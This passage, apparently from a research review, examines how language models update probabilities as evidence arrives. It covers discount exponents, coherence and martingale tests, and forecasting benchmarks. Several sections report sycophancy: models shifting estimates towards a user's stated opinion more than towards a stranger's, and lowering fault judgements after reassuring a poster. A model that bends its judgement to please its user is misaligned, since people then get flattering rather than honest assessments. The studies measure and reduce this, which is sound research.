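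Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, describe forgetting as a prior exponent γ below 1 at every update, with an evidence exponent of 1. With repeated evidence, the log-odds again approach a fixed point, E/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9, they can never exceed the equivalent of ten equally strong observations.

This limit is a handicap when the truth stays fixed, but it helps a reasoner adapt when the truth changes. Suppose 50 observations each favour one hypothesis by a ratio of 2. The truth then switches, and every later observation favours the other hypothesis by the same ratio. A reasoner who assumes that nothing has changed needs another 50 observations to return to even odds, while one with a γ of 0.9 passes even odds after seven.

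Zhang and colleagues tested small versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma on sequences of 100 observations with such a switch halfway through. In one task a loaded die began to favour a different face, and in the other the average of a series of numbers dropped from 2 to −2. The best-fitting γ was below 1 for every model, and lower for instruction-tuned models than for base models. The gap between a model and its best-fitting filter was typically less than 13% of the total measured error.

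They conclude that models discount old evidence in an orderly way, and the close fit supports this. The discounting may not be a mistake, because an ideal reasoner who thought that the die might change would also give recent rolls more weight. The discount factors that Gupta and colleagues fitted to coin flips also came from a changing environment, so that discounting may not be a mistake either. Testing models with a fixed die, and telling them that it is fixed, would separate forgetting from a reasonable suspicion of change.

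### One hundred coin flips

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compared models with an exact Bayesian answer over many rounds. The researchers tested seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each model saw 100 flips of a coin whose true chance of heads was 25%, 50% or 75%. After seeing part of the sequence, the model predicted the next flip, and the researchers read the probability of heads from its tokens. The prompt described the coin's bias as unknown. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the Bayesian answer follows the same formula as Dawid's rain forecasts, so 15 heads in 20 flips give (15 + 1)/(20 + 2), or 73%.

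The models' estimates generally moved in the right direction. Larger models separated the three coins more clearly but frequently went too far towards 0% or 100%, while small models tended to stay too close to 50%.

The large models' error may come from guessing the more likely outcome rather than from over-updating their beliefs about the coin. The prompt was "Predict the next flip", and the only allowed replies were A and B. For a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, the best single guess is always heads, so a model trained to give its best answer might put nearly all its token probability on heads while representing the coin's bias correctly. One number per round can't distinguish this from an exaggerated belief about the coin, but asking the models to state the chance of heads would help.

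The number of flips per message also affected the results, especially for small models. When Qwen 2.5 3B received one flip per message, its average distance from the Bayesian answer was 26.4 percentage points. This fell to 15.3 with ten flips per message and was 18.2 with all 100 in one message. The evidence was the same in every case, so an exponent fitted to such data would partly reflect the message format.

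When a problem's likelihoods are unknown, it is unclear whether a model updates too much or too little. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) adds up the changes in a model's log-odds as it reads 16 pieces of evidence about a scientific hypothesis. Qwen3 without reasoning moved furthest towards the truth, enough to take a belief from 50% to 73%. Claude Opus 5 moved least, enough to take it from 50% to 58%. The total doesn't depend on the starting belief, so it allows a fair comparison of how far the models moved. But nobody knows how far the evidence should have moved them, so Opus may have updated too little or Qwen too much.

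### Better inference without better predictions

In another BayesBench task, the hidden state matters only because it helps to predict something else. Each model read 50 film ratings from one user, along with descriptions of four types of user. It had to work out the user's type and predict the user's rating of another film. The researchers replaced the titles and genres with labels such as "Item 14", so the models had to rely on the numbers.

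Total variation distance measures how far each model's distribution is from the Bayesian one. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. On the scale below, 0 is a perfect match and 100 is complete disagreement.

| Model | Distance for user type | Distance for rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
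| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

The larger models were better at identifying the user's type but worse at giving a distribution over ratings. Qwen 32B, for instance, ranked second on user type and last on ratings. Rating predictions improved in some cases when the model was told which type it had just judged most likely, but the gains were small and uneven.

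Part of this may again be overconfidence. If the correct probabilities for one to five stars are 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%, a model that puts 100% on three stars has the right average rating but a distance of 60. In the experiment, the error in the average rating generally fell or levelled off as evidence accumulated, even though the full distributions were poor. Some distance was also unavoidable, because the prompt gave each type's average rating for each film, while the Bayesian calculation used the whole distribution.

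Samanta and colleagues found a similar gap when simulated patients described their symptoms over several messages. Some patients exaggerated or downplayed their symptoms. By the middle of the conversation, the best models gave the patient's true reporting style a probability of about 80%. Yet their errors about how urgently the patient needed care stayed roughly the same from one message to the next. This task has no exact Bayesian answer, so the researchers compared the models' judgments with the urgency labels in the data. Even when patients reported accurately, the models misjudged between 54% and 95% of the cases labelled "urgent", often treating them as emergencies.

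A model's own replies can also influence later revisions. In a task based on Reddit posts about personal conflicts, models gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault when they talked with a simulated poster than when they read the facts in order. Larger models reduced this bias as more facts emerged, but most of the smaller ones kept it. In the conversations, the model based each new estimate on text that included its own earlier reassurance. The simulated poster also rephrased the facts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model's replies.

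### Discounting by the number of examples

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, also use α for an exponent, but theirs applies to the number of examples in a prompt. They gave models up to 128 example answers that fitted a particular personality, such as a narcissistic one, and measured how likely the next answer was to fit it too.

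Their starting point is an earlier finding that a model's loss on the nth example, above some minimum, falls roughly as A/n^α. Adding this up over N examples gives approximately

A × N^(1−α) / (1 − α)

If each example carried the same weight, the total would grow in proportion to N. Bigelow and colleagues therefore multiply the evidence by a discount proportional to N^(−α), and write the log-odds that the model will adopt the personality as

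log-odds = b + g × N^(1−α)

Here b is the prior log-odds and g sets the strength of the examples. In this formula, α = 0 means no discount, whereas the joint exponent is 1 for a Bayesian.

This kind of discounting behaves quite differently from forgetting, because the prior exponent is still 1 and the total evidence can grow without limit. The table shows how much total evidence each rule retains after N independent examples of equal strength, in units of the evidence from one example.

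| Rule | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Joint exponent of 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Prior exponent of 0.9 at every step | 1 | 6.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Discount by number, α = 0.5 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |

After 100 examples, the last two rules have the same total, so a single measurement at that point couldn't distinguish them. Further examples add to the total only under the discount by number. That rule also keeps the whole prior, while the rule with a prior exponent of 0.9 has lost more than 99.99% of it by the 100th example.

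The formula predicts a sudden change in behaviour, because the log-odds must cross zero before the personality becomes more likely than not. With α at 0.5, g at 1 and prior log-odds of −5, this takes 25 examples, and with prior log-odds of −10 it takes 100. Bigelow and colleagues shifted this crossing point with activation steering, which adds a vector to the network's internal activations. Within a moderate range, steering added a roughly constant amount to the log-odds, as a change of prior would. For Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted and observed crossing points correlated at 0.97.

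The formula fits impressively well given that it has only four parameters, counting the effect of steering, but it describes averages over many prompts instead of individual updates. The fit also doesn't show whether the discount is an error. The formula treats every example as equally informative, but 100 answers from the same personality test may repeat much of the same information, in which case an ideal reasoner would discount them too.

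## Tests of updating that need no known answer

When nobody knows how far a piece of evidence should move a belief, researchers can compare a model's probabilities with one another. In a coherence test, they ask for the model's prior and likelihoods, calculate the posterior these imply, and compare it with the posterior the model gives. In a martingale test, they need only the prior and the posterior, and check whether the prior predicts the direction of the update.

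### Comparing a posterior with the model's own numbers

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested models that had gone through pretraining but no post-training. In one of their ten categories the possible answers are novelists. The researchers read the token probabilities of "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" after the words "My favourite author is", with and without an earlier sentence such as "I prefer reading social observers". They also read the probability of "social observers" when the text had already named Austen or Shakespeare as the favourite. For two answers A and B and evidence E, they then calculate

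expected update = log [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

observed update = log [P(A | E) / P(B | E)] − log [P(A) / P(B)]

Under Bayes' rule, the factor by which evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses equals the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under them. If the phrase "social observers" is four times as probable after Austen's name as after Shakespeare's, reading that phrase should multiply the odds of Austen against Shakespeare by four. A language model computes the odds and the ratio from different texts, so its design does not guarantee that they will agree in this way.

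The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed updates over 6,460 combinations of answers, evidence and earlier conversation. It was 0.48 for a GPT-2 model with 140 million parameters and 0.74 for Qwen 2.5 14B. Across all the models, it correlated at 0.91 with the logarithm of the parameter count. Qwen 2.5 14B was the largest model tested, so the trend may not extend to current commercial models, which are much larger and have gone through post-training.

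Because the coefficient is a correlation, it doesn't show whether the updates are the right size. The slope of observed against expected updates does, and it is an evidence exponent with the prior exponent fixed at 1. The slopes Imran and colleagues list range from 0.30 to 0.48, so every model with a listed slope updated less than its own likelihoods implied.

Measurement error probably explains part of why the measured slopes are below 1. The probability of a long phrase depends on its wording as well as its meaning, which adds irrelevant variation to the expected updates and lowers the slope. Consistent with this, Imran and colleagues found lower slopes for less probable evidence. If such variation caused all the scatter, the true slope would be the measured slope divided by the squared correlation. For the largest listed model in each of the five families, that gives 0.74 to 0.93, still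 below 1.

Imran and colleagues also tried the mean squared difference between expected and observed updates. They rejected it because a model that gives every token the same probability would always have expected and observed updates of zero, and therefore no error.

### When the user has an opinion

Atwell and colleagues used coherence to study sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. A user's opinion can be real evidence, so a model is not necessarily wrong to update on it. They therefore asked for each posterior in three ways: with the evidence alone, with a named stranger's opinion added, and with the same opinion attributed to the user. The questions were about how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether a custom was socially acceptable.

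When the models gave a single percentage, adding the user's opinion raised the log-odds of the outcome the user favoured by 0.15 (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 1.16 (Llama 3.2 1B). Those shifts would move a 50% estimate to 54% and 76% respectively. All six models moved further for the user's opinion than for the stranger's.

The user's opinion had a mixed effect on coherence. When a model's posterior was already higher than its own probabilities implied and the opinion raised it further, the error necessarily grew. If the posterior had been too low, an upward shift usually reduced the error, which Atwell and colleagues call being right for the wrong reason. Their implied posterior also leaves out the opinion itself, since they never asked how likely the user would be to hold it if the outcome were true or false. A model that gave the opinion reasonable weight would therefore count as less coherent.

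As mentioned earlier, recalibrating the priors reduced the error only when Atwell and colleagues adjusted the posteriors to match. They did this by multiplying the posterior odds by the same factor as the prior odds. For example, a model might have a prior of 50%, give likelihoods with a ratio of 9, and state a posterior of 75% when its own numbers imply 90%:

| | Prior | Implied posterior | Stated posterior | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
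|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 50% | 90% | 75% | 15 | 1.10 |
| Only the prior corrected, to 90% | 90% | 98.8% | 75% | 24 | 3.30 |
| Both corrected, prior to 90% | 90% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 2 | 1.10 |
| Both corrected, prior to 10% | 10% | 50% | 25% | 25 | 1.10 |

Correcting both multiplies the implied and stated odds by the same number, so the gap between them in log-odds cannot change. The gap in percentage points can shrink or grow, depending on where the corrected probabilities fall. The improvement Atwell and colleagues measured is in squared percentage error, so it doesn't show that the models used the evidence better. Probabilities of exactly 0% or 100% are an exception, because their log-odds are infinite. After recalibration, the share of implied posteriors at these extremes fell from 16.7% to 4.9%.

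### Likelihoods of zero

Extreme likelihoods cause a different problem in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026). The paper repeats a 2019 experiment on people, using GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the human participants. A man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model gives the probability that the man is the doctor, is told that one of the two recently performed surgery, and gives a new probability. It also estimates the share of doctors and the share of nurses who perform surgery.

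In at least 99% of trials, the models put the share of nurses at exactly 0%. The likelihood ratio is then infinite, so the implied posterior is 100% whatever the prior. All 210 of Claude's posteriors were 100% when it estimated these shares first, but its median posterior was 95% when it estimated them last. That is five percentage points below the implied value but infinitely far from it in log-odds, so how coherent Claude appears depends on both the order of the questions and the scale.

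The "hypocrisy" is Vitali and Banaji's conclusion that the models condemn others for reasoning they use themselves. After solving a similar problem about a pilot and a flight attendant, the models read that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and that "Person X" thought the man more likely to be a doctor. People's median ratings of this view for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justice were 3 or 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, while GPT-4o's were all 2 and Claude's were all 1.

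The charge is weaker than it looks, at least for accuracy. If no nurse performs surgery, anyone who has performed it is certainly a doctor, so the man and the woman are equally likely to be doctors and Person X is wrong. People who accept that some nurses perform surgery can't defend themselves this way. Claude's lowest possible ratings for fairness and justice are also harder to explain this way, because a mistaken estimate need not be unfair.

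### Training a model to update

Atwell and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 1B to prefer whichever of two posteriors was closer to the one implied by its own priors and likelihoods. The model's coherence improved, and its shift towards the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.70 in log-odds. This training needs no correct answers, but it gives the model no information about whether those priors and likelihoods are accurate.

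Another approach is to train a model on the answers of an ideal Bayesian. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, examined two versions of Gemma 2 9B that Linlu Qiu and colleagues had trained to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user prefers, so it can learn how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. One version learned from the user's actual choices, and the other from the recommendations of a Bayesian program, which are sometimes wrong because the program has seen only a few choices.

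The version trained on the Bayesian's guesses agreed with the Bayesian 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on the right answers. Before either kind of training, the model was near the chance level of one in three. Training on the guesses probably produced more agreement because the right answers include choices that nobody could have predicted from the evidence so far, whereas the Bayesian's guesses depend only on that evidence.

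Tsvilodub and colleagues then applied the coherence test to the model's internal activations. They trained linear classifiers to read the model's beliefs about the user from these activations, and calculated which flight those beliefs favoured. For the version trained on the Bayesian's guesses, the calculated choices agreed with the Bayesian 86% of the time, only slightly more than the model's own recommendations did (84%). For the other version, the calculated choices agreed 78% of the time and the recommendations 69%, so its activations contained useful information that its recommendations did not reflect.

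Experiments that changed the activations supported this. When the researchers inserted a belief that the user cared strongly about something, such as price, the first version gave the recommendation that the new belief called for 77% of the time, with equal weight given to cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it should not. The second version did so 52% of the time, close to chance. The effect did not come from any single layer or token. The researchers needed the task's known Bayesian answer to train the classifiers, so the same method would be difficult to apply to a news report.

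### Predicting an update from the prior

Martingale tests don't require likelihoods. The patient with a 20% prior has a 26% chance of testing positive, which would raise the probability of infection to 69%, and a 74% chance of testing negative, which would lower it to 2.7%. The average of the two posteriors, weighted by those chances, is 20%, the same as the prior. This equality holds for any evidence, so someone who expects their probability to rise on average should already have raised it.

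He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a regression:

posterior − prior = M × prior + constant + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score, which is zero if the property holds. A positive score means that high probabilities tend to rise and low ones to fall, a pattern He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, the average update from a prior of 80% is six percentage points higher than from a prior of 20%.

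The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a paper. GPT-4o estimated the belief expressed after each step of a model's written reasoning. With chain-of-thought reasoning, 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for ChangeMyView. Each score measures the effect for a single step, so the effect can build up over a long chain.

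Oddly, the three negative scores all came from the paper task, with a prompt that told models to argue only for what they already believed. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions instead, 12 of 18 scores were negative, but none of the 18 differed significantly from zero.

He et al. also found that forecasting set-ups with Martingale Scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. With chain-of-thought reasoning, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to one slightly worse than 0.25. They acknowledge that they did not establish this link for the paper task, although they describe it in a caption as positive in every setting.

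### Why a martingale test depends on calibration

The martingale property holds when the expectation is taken using the agent's own probabilities for each kind of evidence. In a researcher's data, the world determines how often each kind arrives. For a Bayesian with accurate likelihoods, these frequencies match the agent's probabilities only if the prior is correct.

In the earlier example, a model with both exponents at 1 has a prior of 90%, where the correct prior is 75%, and receives evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Its prior implies that favourable evidence will arrive 70% of the time, which would keep its average posterior at 90%. Favourable evidence actually arrives 62.5% of the time, so the average posterior is 88%. If the model's priors are 90%, 50% and 10% equally often, where the correct priors are 75%, 50% and 25%, its Martingale Score is −0.04, even though it always applies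 Bayes' rule correctly.

Priors that are too cautious have the opposite effect. If the same model gives probabilities of 75%, 50% and 25% when the correct ones are 90%, 50% and 10%, it scores +0.12, more than the average in any of the three subjects that He and colleagues tested. Some of what they call entrenchment could therefore be models correcting overly cautious priors. The link with worse Brier scores counts against this explanation for forecasting, since such corrections should improve forecasts.

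For all cases with the same prior, the average update has two parts:

average posterior − prior = (average posterior − frequency) + (frequency − prior)

The frequency is the share of those cases in which the hypothesis is true. The first bracket is the average error of the posteriors, and the second is the error of the prior with its sign reversed. Researchers can calculate the left side without the answers, but they need the answers to find out how much each bracket contributes to it.

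A model can be calibrated both before and after it sees the evidence and still not score zero. Suppose it assigns 40% to half of a set of hypotheses and 60% to the other half, and 40% of the first half and 60% of the second are true. After seeing some evidence, it assigns 50% to every hypothesis. It is still calibrated, because half of all the hypotheses are true. But every 40% rose by ten points and every 60% fell by ten, so the score is −1. The posteriors match the overall frequency but not the frequency within each half. A score of zero is guaranteed if the priors are calibrated and the posteriors are also calibrated separately at each level of the prior.

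Researchers usually read a negative score as over-reaction to evidence, yet this model has simply lost what it knew. The score also can't distinguish the two exponents. The table shows what it would be for the patient's test if half the patients had a correct prior of 20% and half a correct prior of 80%:

| Prior exponent | Evidence exponent | Average posterior from a 20% prior | Martingale Score |
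|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 17% | +0.11 |
| 1 | 2 | 25% | −0.17 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 25% | −0.17 |
| 2 | 1 | 10% | +0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 26% | −0.21 |

A model that counts the evidence twice gets the same score as one that gives its prior half the weight it should. A model that ignores all evidence scores zero because its beliefs never change, so a score of zero doesn't show that a model updates correctly.

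### Noise in the prior

Random variation in a model's answers also makes the score negative. If a model happens to give an unusually high prior, its next answer will probably be lower even if it learns nothing. For a Bayesian model whose true priors have variance V, independent noise with variance σ² produces a score of

−σ² / (V + σ²)

If the noise is roughly normal and the true priors have a standard deviation of 20 points, perfectly Bayesian models with as much noise as Jhang measured in Qwen3-8B and GPT-6.1 Sol would score about −0.15 and −0.01, respectively. A researcher could avoid this bias by asking for the prior twice, using one answer to calculate the update and the other to predict it. Noise can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found, because it lowers the scores.

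*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found negative scores. The study had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose experiments in search of the best protein, catalyst or chemical reaction. The models received the results of each batch before choosing the next. Another model estimated, from their reasoning, the probability they assigned to each ingredient being part of the best combination.

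To correct for noise, Akke and colleagues predicted each update from the belief one step earlier, whose random error doesn't enter the update. In their test on a simulated Bayesian with noisy answers, the ordinary Martingale Score was −0.035, wrongly suggesting over-reaction, and the corrected score was 0.002, indistinguishable from zero.

### Excess movement

Akke and colleagues used a second measure, from the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, which compares how much beliefs move with how much uncertainty they remove. Over a set of possible answers,

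movement = Σ (new probability − old probability)²

uncertainty = 1 − Σ probability²

For a Bayesian, the expected movement of a probability p (the sum of its squared changes) equals the expected fall in uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p). This follows from the martingale property, that the expected change in p is always zero. Each update leaves the expected value of p unchanged and raises the expected value of p² by the expected squared change, so expected uncertainty falls by the same amount.

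The patient's uncertainty starts at 0.32. A positive test raises it to 0.43, with a movement of 0.48, and a negative test lowers it to 0.05, with a movement of 0.06. Weighted by the probability of each result, the average movement and the average fall in uncertainty are both 0.17. The two don't match for either result alone, so the measure is useful only as an average over many cases. Average movement greater than the average fall in uncertainty suggests over-reaction, for example in a model that swings back and forth without becoming more certain. Noise also adds to movement, and Akke and colleagues subtract an estimate of its contribution.

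After these corrections, the models still had positive excess movement and negative Martingale Scores at every step. The first update was about three times as large as later ones. The pattern was similar whether the prompt gave the full chemical names, used generic labels, or disguised the task as a choice among things like cars and animals. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models over-react to new data instead of relying too heavily on their prior knowledge of chemistry.

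The correction assumes that errors at different steps are independent, which is doubtful when one model estimates the beliefs from successive passages of similar reasoning. Errors that faded gradually over several steps would still make the corrected score too low. Overconfident priors could also explain some of the large first update, since a model that starts with unjustified confidence should revise its beliefs substantially once it sees data.

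The two studies' opposite findings may both be right. He et al. measured beliefs while models reasoned without new outside information, whereas Akke et al. gave models new results in every round. A model could become more confident in its initial belief as it reasons, yet still abandon that belief too quickly when it receives new data.

### Belief drift without evidence

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B no evidence to update on. They had it write a long series of answers to one multiple-choice question, each depending on the ones before it. A Bayesian learns nothing about the world from its own guesses, so although its probabilities may change within a series, the average probability of each option across many series should be the same for the tenth answer as for the first.

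On a question from a common-sense test, Llama's average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when the series started with five answers that the model had given independently to the ordinary question. Kim and colleagues suggest that the earlier answers act as a summary of the model's uncertainty, and that this summary is too short at first to be much use. They also trained models to avoid the drift, and report better calibration with no loss of accuracy.

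Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. The model that went from 40% or 60% to 50% had an average of 50% throughout, but anyone who knew its prior could have predicted every update.

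## Forecasts and clinical judgements that change as evidence arrives

Martingale tests assess a model's updates as a group, so they can't show whether one news story should have moved a forecast from 40% to 50% or to 70%. Answering that would require the story's likelihood ratio, which nobody can measure because each story appears only once and its value as evidence depends on what the forecaster has already read.

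Medical tests are easier, but only when their error rates are known. *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026) describes the standard advice for uncertain error rates, which is to repeat the calculation for every plausible value and get a range of updated probabilities from a single prior. Suppose the infection test detects 90% of infections, but its false-positive rate is somewhere between 5% and 20%. The likelihood ratio is then between 4.5 and 18, and a positive result raises a prior of 20% to between 53% and 82%. If a researcher assumed a ratio of 9, they could calculate an evidence exponent anywhere from 0.68 to 1.32 for a model that updated correctly on the true ratio. A full patient record is harder still, because its measurements depend on one another, so their likelihood ratios can't simply be multiplied.

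Researchers therefore use substitutes for the exponent. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) tracks the probability a model gives to the reference diagnosis as clinical findings arrive, along with the entropy of its list of diagnoses. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread, so it also falls when the probability concentrates on a wrong diagnosis. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) scores updates from 1 to 5, in effect replacing the likelihood ratio with the scorer's judgement. A model gets 1 if it ignores important evidence or updates in the wrong direction, and 2 if it substantially over- or under-reacts.

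### Following the crowd

Another substitute is the movement of human forecasts. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) introduces EvolveCast, a set of 1,613 pairs, each matching a yes-or-no question from the forecasting site Metaculus with a news article. At least 100 people had made forecasts on each question. The researchers treated a new comment on a question as a sign that something might have happened, searched for articles from the week before the comment, and kept the one closest to it in meaning.

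The model makes one forecast as of the question's opening date, without news, and another as of the article's date, with its headline. Yuan and colleagues compare the change in its forecast, Δp, with the change in the crowd's, Δh. For direction, they label each change up, down or still, and count how often the labels match. For size, they use the mean squared difference:

(1/N) Σ (Δp − Δh)²

Yuan and colleagues tested six small models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The models' stated confidence moved in the same direction as the crowd's in 22% to 35% of cases. The root-mean-square difference was 15 to 16 percentage points. They conclude that models often get the direction right but respond too weakly.

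The figures support both claims only weakly. Choosing among three labels at random would match the crowd a third of the time on average, although the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model matched it 49% of the time when the prompt asked only for the direction. Jhang points out that the paper doesn't directly compare how far models and people moved. A squared difference is the same whether a model moves ten points too little or ten points too far.

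The design also makes agreement difficult. Models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so their smallest possible change was about ten percentage points, while any movement by the crowd counted as up or down. The crowd's change reflects everything people learned between the two dates, but the model saw only one headline, so a smaller update may have been correct. Giving the models every stored headline from that period didn't help, and agreement fell from 35% to 32% for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

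The researchers also rescale the crowd's probability P for the correct outcome to 1/(1 + exp(−log₂ 2P)). This leaves 50% unchanged but turns 90% into 70%, so a model that matched the crowd's move from 50% to 90% would count as moving 20 points too far.

EvolveCast measures calibration as the squared distance between a model's forecast and the crowd's. It doesn't score forecasts against the final outcome, because a forecast of 20% for something that later happens may have been right given what people knew at the time. The squared distance grew by 0.021 to 0.024 after the models read the news, but forecasts can differ from the crowd's and still be calibrated.

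More capable models follow events better. In *FutureSim* (2026), which replays world events to test forecasting agents, GPT 5.5's updates matched the movement of several prediction markets and sometimes preceded it. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models forecast 230 events from the prediction market Polymarket at successive dates, using only news published by each date. The study's Brier score sums the squared errors over all possible outcomes, so it runs higher than the version for yes-or-no events. A forecast that spread probability evenly over the outcomes would score 0.771.

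With search tools, the models' average score improved from 0.670 early in an event to 0.606 by its final third. Without them, it stayed near 0.769. The market's score improved about two and a half times as much as that of the models with search tools, from 0.597 to 0.438, although traders may have had information that the news archive lacked. The models' forecasts tended to improve more when there was more new evidence, with an average gain between dates of 0.071 when there was most and 0.007 when there was least.

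GPT-5.5's top answer was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 56.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol had the better Brier score, at 0.554 against 0.564. Neither result measures updating directly, because in this part of the test the models started afresh at each date without seeing their earlier forecasts. When Ye and colleagues let the models keep a notebook of their beliefs, Brier scores improved for six models and worsened for the other six.

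### The update slope and its ceiling

Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, measure how far forecasts move towards the actual outcome. For each resolved yes-or-no question, a language model writes an "evidence ladder" with four levels: no context, neutral background, a short summary of facts, and further facts with analysis. Each model under test makes three forecasts at every level, and the researchers average them. They then take the probability that the model gave to whatever actually happened, which they call a₀ at the lowest level and a₃ at the highest, and fit a straight line through the four values. The gradient of this line is the update slope:

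slope = [3(a₃ − a₀) + (a₂ − a₁)] / 10

A model that goes from 50% to 55%, 60% and 70% has a slope of 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points per level.

The slope differs from a belief-update exponent because it also depends on the model's starting probability. Suppose each level above the lowest adds independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the truth, and two models apply Bayes' rule perfectly. The first model initially assigns the truth a probability of 50%, which rises to 67%, 80% and 89%, giving a slope of 0.130. The second starts at 90% and rises to 95%, 97% and 99%, giving a slope of 0.028. Both models have an exponent of 1, but the first model's slope is more than four times the second's.

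Jenkins and Cardei prove that the starting forecast limits the slope. If d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the changes from each level to the next, the formula becomes

slope = (3d₁ + 4d₂ + 3d₃) / 10

If the forecast never moves away from the truth, none of these changes is negative, and together they can't exceed the room left above the starting forecast, 1 − a₀. The middle change has the largest weight, so the steepest slope comes from using all the room there:

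slope ≤ 0.4 × (1 − a₀)

A model that starts at 50% therefore can't have a slope above 0.20, and one that starts at 80% can't have a slope above 0.08. This limit assumes that forecasts never move away from the truth, which was true of only 34% of the individual sequences, so Jenkins and Cardei apply it only to each model's average forecasts. These averages fell by at most 2.9 points from one level to the next, which raises the limit by no more than about 0.006.

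The paper's title refers to "prior calibration", but the ceiling depends on how close the starting forecasts are to the outcomes, which is different from calibration. Forecasters A and C from the earlier example are both perfectly calibrated. A always says 50%, so its ceiling is 0.20. C says 80% or 20% and is right 80% of the time, so it gives the true outcome 68% on average and its ceiling is 0.128. Forecaster B is overconfident, but it gives the true outcome 77% on average, so its ceiling is the lowest of the three, at 0.092.

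### What the ladder's builder knows

Jenkins and Cardei built the ladders twice for the same 40 questions from the prediction site Manifold. In one version, the model writing the ladder knew the outcome but had instructions not to reveal it. In the other, it didn't know. The table gives averages over the seven models tested:

| | Builder knew the outcome | Builder didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true outcome, no context | 52.1% | 51.9% |
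| Probability of the true outcome, highest level | 68.7% | 56.6% |
| Update slope | 0.065 | 0.017 |
| Slope as a share of its ceiling | 34% | 8.5% |

The slope was about four times as steep when the builder knew the outcome. Jenkins and Cardei had checked those ladders for obvious giveaways, such as dates after the question closed, and found a rate of only 1.67%. The informed builder may still have favoured the answer through its choice of facts, or the uninformed builder may have produced weaker evidence, particularly for questions whose decisive facts emerged late. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

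In either case, the slope depends heavily on the ladder, much as Farmer and colleagues' exponent depended on the evidence encoding. The order of the models also changed, with GPT-5 mini going from the steepest slope when the builder knew the outcome to the fifth steepest when it didn't. With the uninformed builder, the slopes were too small for any measure based on them to rank the models usefully.

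### Controlling for the starting forecast

Jenkins and Cardei tested whether models that move towards the truth also end with better forecasts. Using the data from the uninformed builder, they regressed the final Brier score on the average change over the first two steps, (a₂ − a₀)/2. The coefficient was −0.506, so a total rise of 20 points over those steps went with a final Brier score about 0.05 lower. When they added the starting forecast's Brier score to the regression, the coefficient became −1.655, and the same rise went with a final score about 0.17 lower. The other set of ladders gave almost the same result, with the coefficient going from −0.531 to −1.781.

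The link is stronger because the control separates how far a forecast moved from how far it could have moved. If the event happens, a forecast that rose from 20% to 50% has a worse Brier score than one that rose from 80% to 85%, even though it moved much further. Comparing forecasts with similar starting points removes this problem.

However, some of the link is nearly automatic, because a forecast that has approached the truth by the third level will usually still be near it at the fourth. If the fourth level left forecasts unchanged, the coefficient would be about −2 for small moves from 50%. Jenkins and Cardei acknowledge this persistence and say that the coefficient does not measure updating skill in isolation.

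The sample is also small. Differences between questions accounted for 85.2% of the variation in final Brier scores, and differences between the seven models for only 0.5%. Before repeating the test on two more pools of 40 questions, the researchers registered nine predictions. Three failed, all about the relationship between starting forecasts and slopes. Models with worse starting forecasts had steeper slopes on Manifold and on questions about counts of conflict events, but shallower ones on questions from the benchmark ForecastBench. In every pool, the slopes stayed below the ceiling and all the models moved towards the truth on average. The two added pools used only ladders whose builder knew the outcome.

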